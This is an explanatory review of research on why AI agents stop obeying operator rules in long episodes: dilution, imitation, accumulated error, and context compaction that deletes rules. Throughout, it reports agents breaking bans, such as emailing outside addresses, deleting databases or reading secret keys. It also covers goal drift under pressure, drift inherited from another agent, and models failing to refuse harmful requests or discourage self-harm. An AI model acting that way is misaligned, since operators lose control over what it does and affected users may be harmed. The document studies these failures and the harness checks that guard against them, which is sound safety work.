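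Models that work with images show a clearer decline. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that these models refused harmful requests less often after more tool calls. That trend could partly reflect selection, since a model that refuses at once makes few calls. When the researchers repeated the original request and image just before the model's final decision, every model they tested became more likely to refuse on every benchmark. The safety training evidently still worked once the harmful request was prominent again.

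In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real chats from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, and scored newer models' replies at each point. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 percent of replies. The rate was 41.1 percent when 350 earlier messages from the same conversation were added to the context.

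Those earlier messages included bad replies from the original chatbot, which a model might imitate. Moore and colleagues controlled for this and still found that each additional 100 messages made models about 4 percentage points less likely to discourage harm. With the same control, they found no clear effect of length on flattery or on actively helping with harm. The sample was small, and the conversations had already gone wrong.

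### How common and how large the loss is

The studies measure different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but each shows how much its own measure changed as the context grew:

| Study | What counts as success | Shortest test | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamage, 12 models | Obeying all eight rules | 62% at turn 5 | 48% at turn 25 |
| Canaverde and colleagues, 11 models | Obeying one rule | Turn 1 | 26% lower at turn 50 |
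| Zhu and Yuan, seven models | Obeying one rule and doing the task | 91% at turn 3 | 90% at turn 12 |
| Zhu and Yuan, six models | Obeying one rule and doing the task | 94% at turn 12 | 90% at turn 50 |
| Ma and Liu, two models | Keeping 12 facts and rules | 100% | 100% at turn 142 or 200 |
| Fu and colleagues, 15 models | Not fulfilling a harmful request | 100% with no added text | 95% at 64,000 tokens |

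Some loss of obedience is common, but not all language models show it. Over the same 20 turns of the same test, the loss ranged from zero in Gemma 4 31B to 53 percentage points for one rule in Mistral Large 3. Obedience varies as much between rules as between models. At turn 25, Mistral obeyed its ban on "however" in every summary but its ban on bullet points in only 20 percent. An operator would therefore learn little from an average rate of fading about how well a particular model keeps a particular rule.

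Much of the rule-breaking was also present from the start. GPT-4o-mini broke Gamage's rules as often at turn 5 as at turn 25. Claude Code left out the comment about one time in six even when its task was to write a single function. An operator who sees an agent break a rule late in an episode therefore can't assume that it would have obeyed earlier.

The evidence is thinnest for rules like the one in the email example, because none of these studies measured how well a system-prompt ban on an action, such as sending a file, holds up over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Gamage's rules came from a file and McMillan's from a project's instruction file. In the studies by Canaverde and colleagues and by Zhu and Yuan, the rules came from the user. Li and colleagues put instructions in the system prompt and found drift within eight rounds, but they used much older models. The newest models in these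 studies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from spring 2026. Models differ so much that it is risky to apply the figures to later ones.

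## Why compliance falls: dilution, imitation or accumulated error

An agent may obey a rule on turn 5 and break it on turn 25, even though the rule is still in its context. The text added since turn 5 may take weight away from the rule (dilution). The model may also continue patterns in recent text, including its own, so that one lapse makes the next more likely (imitation). Mistakes in earlier steps may also give the agent a false picture of the situation, which leads it to break the rule (accumulated error).

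In the email example, imitation would mean that the agent had sent a file to an outside supplier at noon and was now repeating what it did then. Accumulated error could mean that the agent had written in its notes at noon that Maria Ortiz works in the company's legal department, and was now applying the rule correctly to false information.

Dilution is a form of weakening, and imitation is a form of outweighing. Accumulated error is neither, because the rule can be as strong as ever and have no rival. The explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the agent's history, meaning everything in its context before the current step:

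| Change | If dilution is the cause | If imitation is the cause | If accumulated error is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add unrelated text that contains no lapses | Compliance falls | Compliance holds | Compliance holds |
| Put several lapses into a short history | Compliance holds | Compliance falls | Compliance holds, unless the lapses leave false information behind |
| Correct false information in the agent's notes | No change | No change | Compliance recovers |
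| Give the rule more attention | Compliance recovers | Compliance recovers if the rule can outweigh the examples | Little change |

### Raising attention to the prompt

If a model breaks its rules because they get too little attention, giving them more should help. Li and colleagues tried this with a method called split-softmax, which changes the attention weights in every head. It raises the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total is still 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent and a share of 1 percent becomes 10 percent, so the boost is proportionally larger when the prompt starts with less attention.

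The researchers compared split-softmax with two other methods, using LLaMA2-chat-70B and 16-turn conversations. One method repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three methods lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the researchers compared them at settings that lowered the score by similar amounts.

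For a given loss on MMLU, split-softmax generally kept the chatbot at least as close to its instructions as the other methods did. It did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse in later turns. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round and much less well afterwards. This fits the shrinking prompt offset, because the method amplifies the difference the prompt makes, and that difference gets smaller.

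Dilution alone does not easily explain why repeating the system prompt worked better than split-softmax late in the conversation. Split-softmax increases attention to the prompt by the largest proportion when the prompt's share of attention is smallest, which should be late in the conversation. But repetition, unlike split-softmax, also makes the prompt recent and separates the current request from the chatbot's earlier replies. The comparison used only five system prompts, so the difference may not hold more widely.

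Xiang raised attention in a different way, by adding a bonus to the score of each prompt token except the first:

$$\text{bonus} = s\,\ln\frac{n}{P}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the model can attend to, $P$ is the length of the prompt, and $s$ sets the strength of the boost. If all scores are otherwise equal and $s = 1$, each boosted token gets $n/P$ times the weight of an ordinary token, and the prompt receives about half of the attention however long the context becomes. With $s = 0.5$, a tenfold longer context cuts the prompt's share by a factor of about 3 instead of 10.

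Xiang first measured how the bonus changed the decay of the prompt offset in the trained Pythia-160m. As a control, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The table shows the decay exponent in the last measured layer, along with the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

| Strength $s$ | Exponent with prompt boosted | Change in perplexity | Exponent with later text boosted | Change in perplexity |
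|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | none | 0.65 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

When the text grows tenfold, 22 percent of the offset remains at an exponent of 0.65, and 56 percent remains at 0.25. Boosting the later text instead, as a control, slowed the decay only a little, so the improvement came mainly from attention to the prompt and not from disturbing the model in general. The control probably had some effect because the text just after the prompt already carried some of the prompt's influence.

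A stronger version, fitted separately to each head, stopped the fading altogether, but it raised perplexity by at least 140 percent, so the model was no longer working normally. Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks. This is good evidence about the internal trace, which is different from whether the model obeys its instructions.

Xiang therefore tested behaviour too, with small models trained to follow instructions. The system prompt told them to answer only in French, and each had to write 2,048 tokens. The share of answers that stayed in French throughout rose from 31 percent with no bonus to 94 percent with $s = 0.5$ for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. For the next size up, with 1.5 billion parameters, it rose from 84 percent to between 94 and 100 percent, depending on the bonus. A constant bonus worked as well as one that grew with the context and had the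 same average strength.

In another test, an English-speaking user asked the larger model for a new chapter of a story in each of eight turns. The model wrote entirely in French in 25 of 32 conversations with no bonus, 29 with a growing bonus and 28 with a constant bonus of the same average strength. At a lower strength, it did so in 27 with either kind of bonus. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

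Increasing attention to an instruction can make a model follow it, at least in the smallest model, but this doesn't show that a loss of attention caused the drop in compliance. If growing dilution were the main problem, an attention bonus that grows with the context should work clearly better than a constant one, but it didn't.

A boost can also restore compliance when a rule was outweighed rather than weakened. In the outweighed case from the email example, the odds of sending the contract were 10,000 to 1 without the rule, and the rule divided them by 1,000. If a boost made the rule divide them by a million instead, the odds would fall to 1 to 100 and the agent would obey.

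The boosts had side effects besides worse prediction. When the larger model wrote a single long answer, it discussed its instruction in the second half between 56 and 69 percent of the time, up from 19 percent without the boosts. Much of that text was filler that the model wrote after its story had ended, because the test required a fixed length. In the eight-turn conversations, the extra talk about the instruction appeared mainly in the first reply, and replies became about 10 percent shorter.

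### Copying from the conversation

In Li and colleagues' dialogues, the chatbots also began to follow instructions meant for their partners. The researchers asked a chatbot its partner's probe question and scored the answer by the partner's test. If the partner's instruction was to sound joyful, for example, they asked the chatbot to describe its most disappointing experience and measured how positive the answer was. The scores, averaged over 200 conversations, rose as the conversations went on.

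Dilution can't explain that rise by itself. It could make a chatbot less likely to write in French, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot would sound more joyful. Drift doesn't require a competing instruction, though, because LLaMA2 also drifted when its partner had no system prompt. Even then, LLaMA2 may have copied its partner's ordinary replies.

Imitation can produce a gradual decline in compliance even if the rule's influence doesn't weaken. Suppose a model breaks a rule on 2 percent of occasions before its first lapse and on 30 percent afterward. By the 25th occasion, 38 percent of runs will already contain a lapse, and the average violation rate will have risen from 2 to 13 percent. The rate will still be 2 percent in runs without a lapse, whereas dilution should raise it in those runs too.

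Comparing finished runs that contain a lapse with those that don't would not show whether one lapse causes another, because some runs are harder from the start. A hard run may have several lapses even if none of them causes the next. A lapse also doesn't have to lead to many more, since McMillan's coding agent often returned to the rule after first breaking it.

Imitation should affect requirements and prohibitions differently. When an agent obeys a requirement, such as beginning with "STATUS:", it leaves an example to copy, and when it lapses, it leaves only an omission. Obeying a prohibition, such as a ban on writing to outsiders, leaves almost no example to copy, but breaking it leaves a clear example of the forbidden act.

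Imitation would therefore help a model keep meeting requirements it already obeys. It would help less with prohibitions, and compliance with them would fall more after a lapse. This could explain part of the asymmetry that Gamage reports. The difference is one of degree, though, because some prohibitions also leave something to copy. For example, a summary with no bullet points shows how to write without them. Examples of obedience also did not prevent the decline in McMillan's sessions.

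### Goal drift in a trading simulation

The most direct tests of imitation in agents come from research on goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails and news articles that contained pressure to pursue a conflicting goal, such as profit, but no direct order to change.

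The main drift score compares the share of its budget that an agent puts into suitable stocks with the share in a baseline run without pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2. A second score measures how far the agent fails to sell unsuitable stocks it already holds.

In the harder version of the test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily before returning to cutting emissions. Drift grew with the length of the profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, it always bought the right stocks, though under pressure it kept a few of the wrong ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps.

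Arike and colleagues then tested which feature of the profit phase caused the drift. They first replaced the phase with a single message that repeated one token to match the original text's length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case and increased only slightly with length. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of dilution, in which all tokens weigh the same. It is weaker evidence against dilution with unequal scores, because an attention head may give very little weight to a meaningless repeated token, as it might to the shipping log in the thought experiment.

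Next, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages from the profit phase but replaced the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these nonsense replies. An agent that copied them could no longer trade, which the researchers scored as complete drift. The experiment shows that a model may copy the form of its earlier replies even when they make no sense. It does not directly test whether a model would copy a sensible but disobedient reply. Most of the correlations between this test and the original drift were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

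In a third test, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued from each other's histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Sonnet's history than after its own, and Sonnet began buying some wrong stocks after GPT-4o mini's. The choice of model had a larger effect than the history.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the original pressure, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. The system prompt still stated the profit goal.

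Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash now drifted further with each step. Models that reason before they answer resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. The two conditions differed in the content of the history, but both put about 30 steps of trading between the system prompt and the decision, so length can't easily explain why the same model succeeded in one and failed in the other.

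A stricter test used each model's own history. After the model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to lower emissions. The new goal was as far back in the context as the old one had been, and the model was under pressure to keep pursuing profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing it. The reasoning version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models usually adopted the new goal. For some models, then, a record of past actions can outweigh the current text of the system prompt.

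These models inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks as well as a pattern to copy. In a test with a 32-step temporary phase, most of the newer models put new money into the right stocks after taking over but failed to sell the wrong ones. A model that was only imitating its predecessor would have kept buying the wrong stocks. The leftover holdings fit accumulated error better, because an earlier agent's mistakes had created a problem that the new agent failed to fix.

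Some of the failure may also have come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini struggled when the system prompt didn't say explicitly that the goal covered stocks already in the portfolio, and followed the goal consistently when the prompt did say so. The effect of an inherited history also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

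Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end what goal it was pursuing. Models that had drifted more were more likely to state the wrong goal, and GPT-4o mini did so in most runs. In these runs recall failed along with compliance, whereas in Zhu and Yuan's test models could usually state the rule they had just broken. But after a takeover, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it effectively.

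### Giving the model a clean history

The clearest way to separate imitation from dilution would be to edit the history of a long episode in which the model had started to break a rule. An experimenter would replace every lapse with a compliant response of about the same length, leaving the rule and the final request unchanged. If compliance returned to its early level, the lapses had caused the decline. If it stayed low, something else had caused it, and dilution would be the first explanation to consider.

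The experiment also needs the opposite condition, in which the experimenter writes lapses into a short history. One version should have another speaker commit the lapses, since Li's chatbots picked up habits from their partners. The edited replies would have to sound like the model's own, or the model might react to the change in style.

Studies of other questions have used parts of this design. Gong's models got worse at the n-back test as n grew, even though their earlier answers were all correct. Hu and Lewis's models drifted further towards the wrong task when their earlier turns contained answers to it. Moore and colleagues found an effect of length even after allowing for bad earlier replies. So imitation and something related to length both seem to matter, but none of these results involves an operator's rule.

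### Errors over many steps

Long episodes contain more violations than short ones even if the agent's compliance rate stays constant. If the agent obeys a rule on 99 percent of occasions, its chance of getting through 100 occasions without a lapse is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent. An operator who counts the episodes with at least one violation could mistake this for fading. Accumulated error can't explain the results of Gamage or of Canaverde and colleagues, because they measured compliance at particular turns and found that the rate fell.

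The arithmetic matters more when each step depends on the one before, since a single mistake can then spoil everything after it. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a separate study from the one on formatting rules, tested this in nine models with 10,664 runs. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find out where the next one was. These are the success rates of four of the models:

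| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

The decline is steeper than it would be if reliability were the same at every step. Qwen2.5-72B's 87 percent at eight steps implies about 98 percent per step, which would give 76 percent at 16 steps, but the actual figure was 13 percent. Across the longer runs, accuracy on individual steps fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. Earlier mistakes could cause that fall by making later answers wrong, but so could dilution and imitation.

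Mittal used three other tasks, such as tracking several account balances, to try to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. In the normal version, the model received one operation per turn, along with the full history. In a shortened version, it received the same operations over the same number of turns, but with only a summary of the current state and the most recent turns. In a third version, it received all the operations in a single message.

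Each time the number of operations doubled, the odds of success fell to 64 percent of their previous value with the full history, 50 percent with the shortened one and 67 percent in the single message. (The paper's log-odds slopes are −0.44, −0.69 and −0.40.) Shortening the history made the decline steeper, when it should have made it gentler if context length had been the main problem.

Shortening the history removed earlier work the agent needed along with text that might have distracted it, so the result is less decisive than it looks. A better test would remove only irrelevant text. The single message contained no earlier replies for the model to copy, and success still fell at about the same rate, so copying its own mistakes can't have been essential to the decline in these tasks.

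The nine models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the study measured whether they completed tasks, not whether they obeyed rules. Its nearest measure of obedience was a count of turns in which the agent's output was not a valid action. Such turns occurred in 21 percent of runs and were more common in longer tasks. Mittal also argues that every agent must eventually collapse because no model is perfectly reliable at each step. That holds only if the agent can't notice and repair mistakes, but GPT-5.1 did so when it took over GPT-4o mini's portfolio.

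For the email agent, accumulated error is most likely to matter when the rule depends on a fact. To follow a ban on writing to outside addresses, the agent must correctly identify which addresses are outside the company, and a wrong entry in its notes can cause a violation hours later. A ban on bullet points doesn't depend on such a fact, so accumulated error is a poor explanation for the formatting failures that Gamage recorded.

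### Reminders near the point of action

A reminder just before a decision often restores compliance, as it did in Zhu and Yuan's test. This helps test the simplest version of dilution, in which all tokens weigh the same. Suppose a 50-token rule starts a 100,000-token context. Adding a second copy at the end raises the rule's share of the text from 0.05 to 0.1 percent, which should help only as much as cutting the context to 50,000 tokens. A reminder that brings compliance back to its first-turn level must work in some other way, probably because it is recent or because it acts as a cue.

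The replacement test by Canaverde and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Models followed a new rule at turn 41 about as well as the first one at turn 1, although the new rule made up a much smaller part of the context. The result is also hard to explain with the simplest version of imitation, because the 40 earlier answers were written without the new rule and the models didn't just continue in the same way.

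Dilution and imitation together could explain why compliance with the later rules fell faster than compliance with the first. A new instruction may initially override the history, but as it gets further back in the context, the many earlier answers that don't follow it may have more influence. Canaverde and colleagues did not test this. Repeating the experiment with the earlier answers edited would show whether they affect compliance.

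Repeating a rule can't do much about accumulated error. If the agent's notes wrongly list Maria Ortiz as an employee, repeating the rule about outside addresses won't stop the agent from emailing her, but a reminder to look up her address might.

*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this. A small model picks out instructions that should last, such as a request to begin every answer with the letter "o". The system keeps these at the start of the context on every turn and includes other past exchanges only if they seem relevant to the current question. Without the protected instructions, the adherence score fell from 8.18 to 1.95.

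That drop is mainly evidence about the effect of deleting a rule from the context. A request to begin with "o" has little in common with a question about sport, so the search for relevant exchanges could leave it out. The model would then answer without the rule, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a rule fades when it stays in the context. The researchers also tested only small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

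### Training models to keep an instruction

Developers can also train models to keep following an early instruction, as Meta did for Llama 2 in 2023 with a method called Ghost Attention. Meta's researchers attached an instruction to every user message in a sample conversation and had a model write the replies. They then removed the instruction from all messages but the first and trained the model on the result. The model learned to follow the instruction late in a conversation without having it repeated.

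Because the method addresses both dilution and imitation, it is weak evidence for either. Training could teach attention heads to give the opening instruction higher scores. But the sample conversations also had clean histories, because the model had seen the instruction before writing every reply, so they gave it little practice in returning to a rule after a lapse. LLaMA2-chat-70B, which this project produced, still drifted within eight rounds when Li and colleagues tested it.

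More recent methods train models to give the system prompt priority over user messages and file contents. Menon and colleagues tested whether this priority also protects against drift. They gave each model the profit goal in the system prompt, then a user message telling it to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time and also resisted drift best.

Among the other models, the ability to follow the system prompt did not go with the ability to resist drift. Qwen3-235B was next best at following the system prompt but was among the most likely to inherit drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always obeyed the user in this test, yet in the earlier one it had switched goals reliably when the researchers edited its system prompt. Training a model to rank instructions by their source may not help much when a rule competes with the model's record of its own past actions,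 since that record isn't an instruction.

Reasoning before acting seems to help some models, as it did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when its goal changed. This may be because the model restates the goal in its reasoning just before it acts. But reasoning helped less with inherited portfolios, where the same model could name the goal and still fail to carry it out.

### Checks outside the context

A program outside the model can also check each action before it happens. Xu and colleagues did this for a robot arm that had to move objects without touching an obstacle. A vision model locates the obstacle, and the harness stores its position outside the context, so the length of the episode doesn't affect it. The agent then proposes a route. A separate program rejects the route if the gripper would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it, and the agent must plan again.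 A second component chooses a safe direction for grasping and releasing objects.

The table gives the share of simulated episodes in which the obstacle didn't move, out of 320 for each entry:

| Setup | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Model with stored skills | 43.8% | 34.4% |
| Model with stored skills and outside checks | 86.9% | 91.9% |

With GPT-6 Astra, the share of tasks completed rose from 50.0 to 81.2 percent, so the checks did not make the arm too cautious to work. In 40 trials on a real arm with GPT-5.5, the share without a collision rose from 45.0 to 82.5 percent.

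The paper gives the growing context as one reason to keep the obstacle's position outside it, but none of the experiments varied the context's length. Xu and colleagues mainly blame planning, since the agent broke a rule it had just restated. The effect of the stored skills supports that explanation. It also somewhat resembles imitation, because the skills came from scenes without obstacles and the agent replayed them without adapting them to the rule. When the obstacle stood close to the target, adding the skills lowered the collision-free share from 50.6 to 19.4 percent with GPT-6 Astra, although the prompt contained the same rule.

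The improvement from the checks can't show which explanation is right, because a program that rejects a dangerous route works regardless of why the agent proposed it. The checks also changed more than one thing. They gave the agent a map of the scene and a way to plan around the obstacle, and the agent learned about the problem from each rejection just before its next attempt.

An outside check for the email rule would be much simpler. The mail server could refuse any message to an address outside the company. If it checked the address itself rather than the agent's notes, it would stop the contract from being sent whether the rule had faded, the agent had copied an earlier lapse, or the notes wrongly listed Maria Ortiz as an employee.

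## When a summary replaces the text that held the rule

The explanations for falling compliance all apply only if the rule is still in the context, and compaction can remove it. If it does, neither extra attention to the prompt nor a clean history can help, because the model can no longer read the rule.

### From a full context to a short summary

Suppose the email agent's window holds 200,000 tokens and its harness compacts the context at 90 percent. When a long attachment takes the count past 180,000, the harness pauses the agent's work to summarize the context. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) that most coding agents compact when the window is about 90 to 95 percent full. Chen cites developers who compact after as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. The agent doesn't always have to pause, because Anthropic lets it keep working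 while the model writes the summary.

The harness sends the old conversation to a model and asks for a summary. The model is usually the one already doing the work, though some harnesses use a cheaper one. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two of these requests. Anthropic's default asks for anything that would help continue the task, such as the current state and the next steps, but doesn't mention rules. The request in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has fixed headings, including one for the user's constraints and preferences.

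The email agent might then write: "Inbox sorted up to 3 p.m. Eighty replies sent. Final contract saved as contract_v3. Maria Ortiz is waiting for it. Next: answer the open threads." This summary is accurate and useful, but it omits the rule about outside addresses. When the employee asks the agent to send the contract to Maria Ortiz, the model reads that she is waiting for it and finds no reason to refuse.

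A summary has little room for rules. In tests by Wang and colleagues, summarizing cut histories of 100,000 tokens to about 350 to 860 tokens, an average reduction of 182 to 1. A 50-token rule, copied in full, would take up roughly a tenth of such a summary.

### What the harness puts back

A summary doesn't need to include a rule if the harness restores the rule separately. The UK AI Security Institute says its testing software keeps the system messages and the input messages that set the task. The software can also warn the model to save important content to a memory file before compaction.

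After compaction, Claude Code reloads the system prompt, the agent's saved memory and the project's main instruction file, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*. It also rereads up to five files that the agent recently worked on. But the harness adds rules for particular folders to the conversation when the agent opens a matching file, so the summary replaces them along with the rest of the conversation. If a rule must survive compaction, Anthropic advises developers to move it to the main instruction file.

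Chen measured how much the channel matters by delivering the same company rules in four ways and then compacting the context. The experiment used three models and five rules:

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message, which the harness preserved | 0 points |
| User's message | 50 points |
| Entry in the agent's stored memory | 45 points |
| Result of a tool call | 33 points |

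This kind of compaction therefore poses little risk to the email rule if the operator writes it in the system prompt. But many rules reach an agent in other ways, such as a morning message from an employee or a policy document that the agent opens with a tool.

### Nine rules before and after compaction

In the main experiment, Chen gave seven models a rule in an unprotected part of the context, followed by ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. Five of the rules were company policies, such as the ban on outside email or a spending limit of $100. The other four forbade acts that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Chen ran each rule three times per model under seven conditions, which makes 1,323 episodes. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation in three of those conditions:

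| Model | No rule given | Rule in the context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rules more often after compaction than when they had never received them. Chen suggests that the summary presents the pending task as routine and leaves out the objection to it. But each rate is based on only 27 episodes, so DeepSeek's difference is only six episodes and could be chance. The evidence that compaction increases violations overall is much stronger. In a second run with five of the models, Chen tested each rule six times per condition instead of three, and compaction raised violations by 37 percentage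 points, plus or minus about six.

Chen then had a separate model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. The agents violated 0 percent of the rules that survived and 38 percent of those that didn't. These figures include runs with hostile text meant to influence the summary, but a check on 81 compaction episodes with three judges gave nearly the same results, 0 and 40 percent.

The most convincing evidence comes from editing a summary by hand, because models could follow rules more often when the summary keeps them for some other reason. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 60 percent of episodes when Chen removed the rule from its summary. It broke them in no episodes when Chen put the rule back, or when it read the full, uncompacted conversation.

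That uncompacted conversation was only about 5,900 tokens long, and Chen ran the check on one model. The result shows that deleting a rule is enough to cause violations, but compliance could also drop in far longer contexts, where other studies found that models break rules that are still in the text.

### Company rules and learned norms

Compaction raised violations of the five company policies by 50 points, but violations of the other four rules by only 6. Among the company policies, the rise ranged from 33 points for a rule about server regions to 67 for a rule that all email must be in English. Violations of the ban on outside email rose by 62 points. Among the other four rules, deletions from a live database rose by 14 points and reads of secret keys by 10, while the models never disclosed the social security number or switched off the security logs.

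The models could refuse dangerous acts even if the summaries dropped the rules against them, because training had already taught them to refuse and compaction doesn't change their weights. But sending a contract to a lawyer is normal, helpful behaviour that only this company forbids. A developer who tests a compacted agent with obviously dangerous requests could therefore find nothing wrong and deploy an agent that has lost every rule specific to the company.

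### Separating length from deletion

Wang and colleagues used much longer contexts, which lets us compare the two kinds of loss. They studied side constraints, which are user instructions about how the agent should do its work, not the task itself. In one test, they put a constraint in the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens. They then gave gpt-oss-120b a request that tested the constraint, such as an instruction to email Sarah after the user had said to draft messages but never send them. The model could either reply or call a tool.

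| What the model could read | Responses that obeyed the constraint |
|---|---|
| Full history, without the constraint | 27.8% |
| Full history, with the constraint at the start | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history that contained the constraint | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the constraint added just before the request | 99.7% |

A fresh constraint raised compliance by 72 points over the level without one. At the start of a full history it raised compliance by 46 points, and after compaction by 4. For this model, then, the long context cost about a third of the constraint's effect, and the summary removed nearly all of the rest. (The percentages leave out responses that the judge couldn't classify, which could shift each figure somewhat.)

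Compaction could hardly reduce compliance in the smaller models, because a rule at the start of the full history already had little effect on them. In a multiple-choice version of the test, a constraint placed there raised compliance by less than 2 points in both Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-E4B, although both followed it almost perfectly when it came just before the question. Preserving the rule during compaction would therefore not have fixed most of their failures to follow it.

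### Why summaries leave rules out

Wang and colleagues planted 15 constraints, one at a time, in histories of chats, tool use and online research. On average, the compacted text kept 17 percent of them. GPT-5.4-mini kept about half, while the other methods averaged 6 percent. Two of those other methods cut text instead of summarizing it.

The wording of the request made a large difference. This table compares Anthropic's general request with the OpenClaw version, which has a heading for constraints:

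| Summariser and kind of history | General request | Request with a heading for constraints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, tool use | 18.5% kept | 36.3% kept |
| gpt-oss-120b, research | 8.4% | 19.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, chat | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, tool use | 53.7% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, research | 26.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, chat | 28.3% | 6.7% |

The heading helped with tool use and research but not with chat. The researchers made each chat history by joining well over a hundred separate conversations, so a constraint from the first one may have looked like part of a finished job. A more explicit request worked better for chat. When they added a sentence to Anthropic's version asking the model to preserve every constraint that should govern later responses, gpt-oss-120b went from keeping 1.3 percent to 24.8 percent, and Qwen3-30B from 3.3 to 37.6 percent. Anthropic lets developers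 replace its default request when the summary omits something the agent will need.

Summaries dropped early constraints more often than late ones. With tool-use histories and the OpenClaw summary request, gpt-oss-120b kept 36 percent of constraints from the start of the history, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the end. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised these figures to 59, 70 and 81 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to distance from the summary request, which comes at the end of the history.

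If they are right, weakening can lead to deletion, because the summariser is itself a language model reading a long context. A rule that has weakened only a little may still keep the model from sending a forbidden email, but if it has too little influence when the model writes the summary, it is left out and lost for the rest of the episode.

The choice of summariser also matters. Chen had three models write summaries for one another and measured violations of the five company policies:

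| Summary written by | Violations when DeepSeek acts | When GLM acts | When Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment because its own summaries usually kept the rule. It broke the rules about half the time when it was given a summary by DeepSeek. Claude broke far fewer rules than DeepSeek after reading DeepSeek's summaries, so Chen's conclusion that the summariser drives the failures and the agent doesn't is slightly too strong.

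GLM's advantage also depended on the harness. With the summariser in LangMem, a widely available memory library, it broke the rules in 14 of 20 episodes. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 percent, and the violation rate rose from 7 to 28 percent.

### What survives in real sessions

Planted constraints may be unusually easy to lose. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent and the harness compacted the conversation at least once. A model extracted 269 constraints that still applied at that point, and another check determined whether the next summary contained them. It contained 81 percent. (A stricter judge put the figure at 75.5 percent.)

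This is far above the 17 percent that Wang and colleagues found, but the studies counted different things. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were product specifications, such as a warning the program should show, which a summariser needs to describe the work. Users had also given their constraints for the task they were working on, whereas the ones Wang planted were often unrelated to the surrounding text.

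Summaries omitted 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8 percent of limits on what the agent could touch, but only 6.2 percent of product specifications. An agent can often recover a lost specification from the code it has already written, but that code won't show that the user asked it to leave a folder alone.

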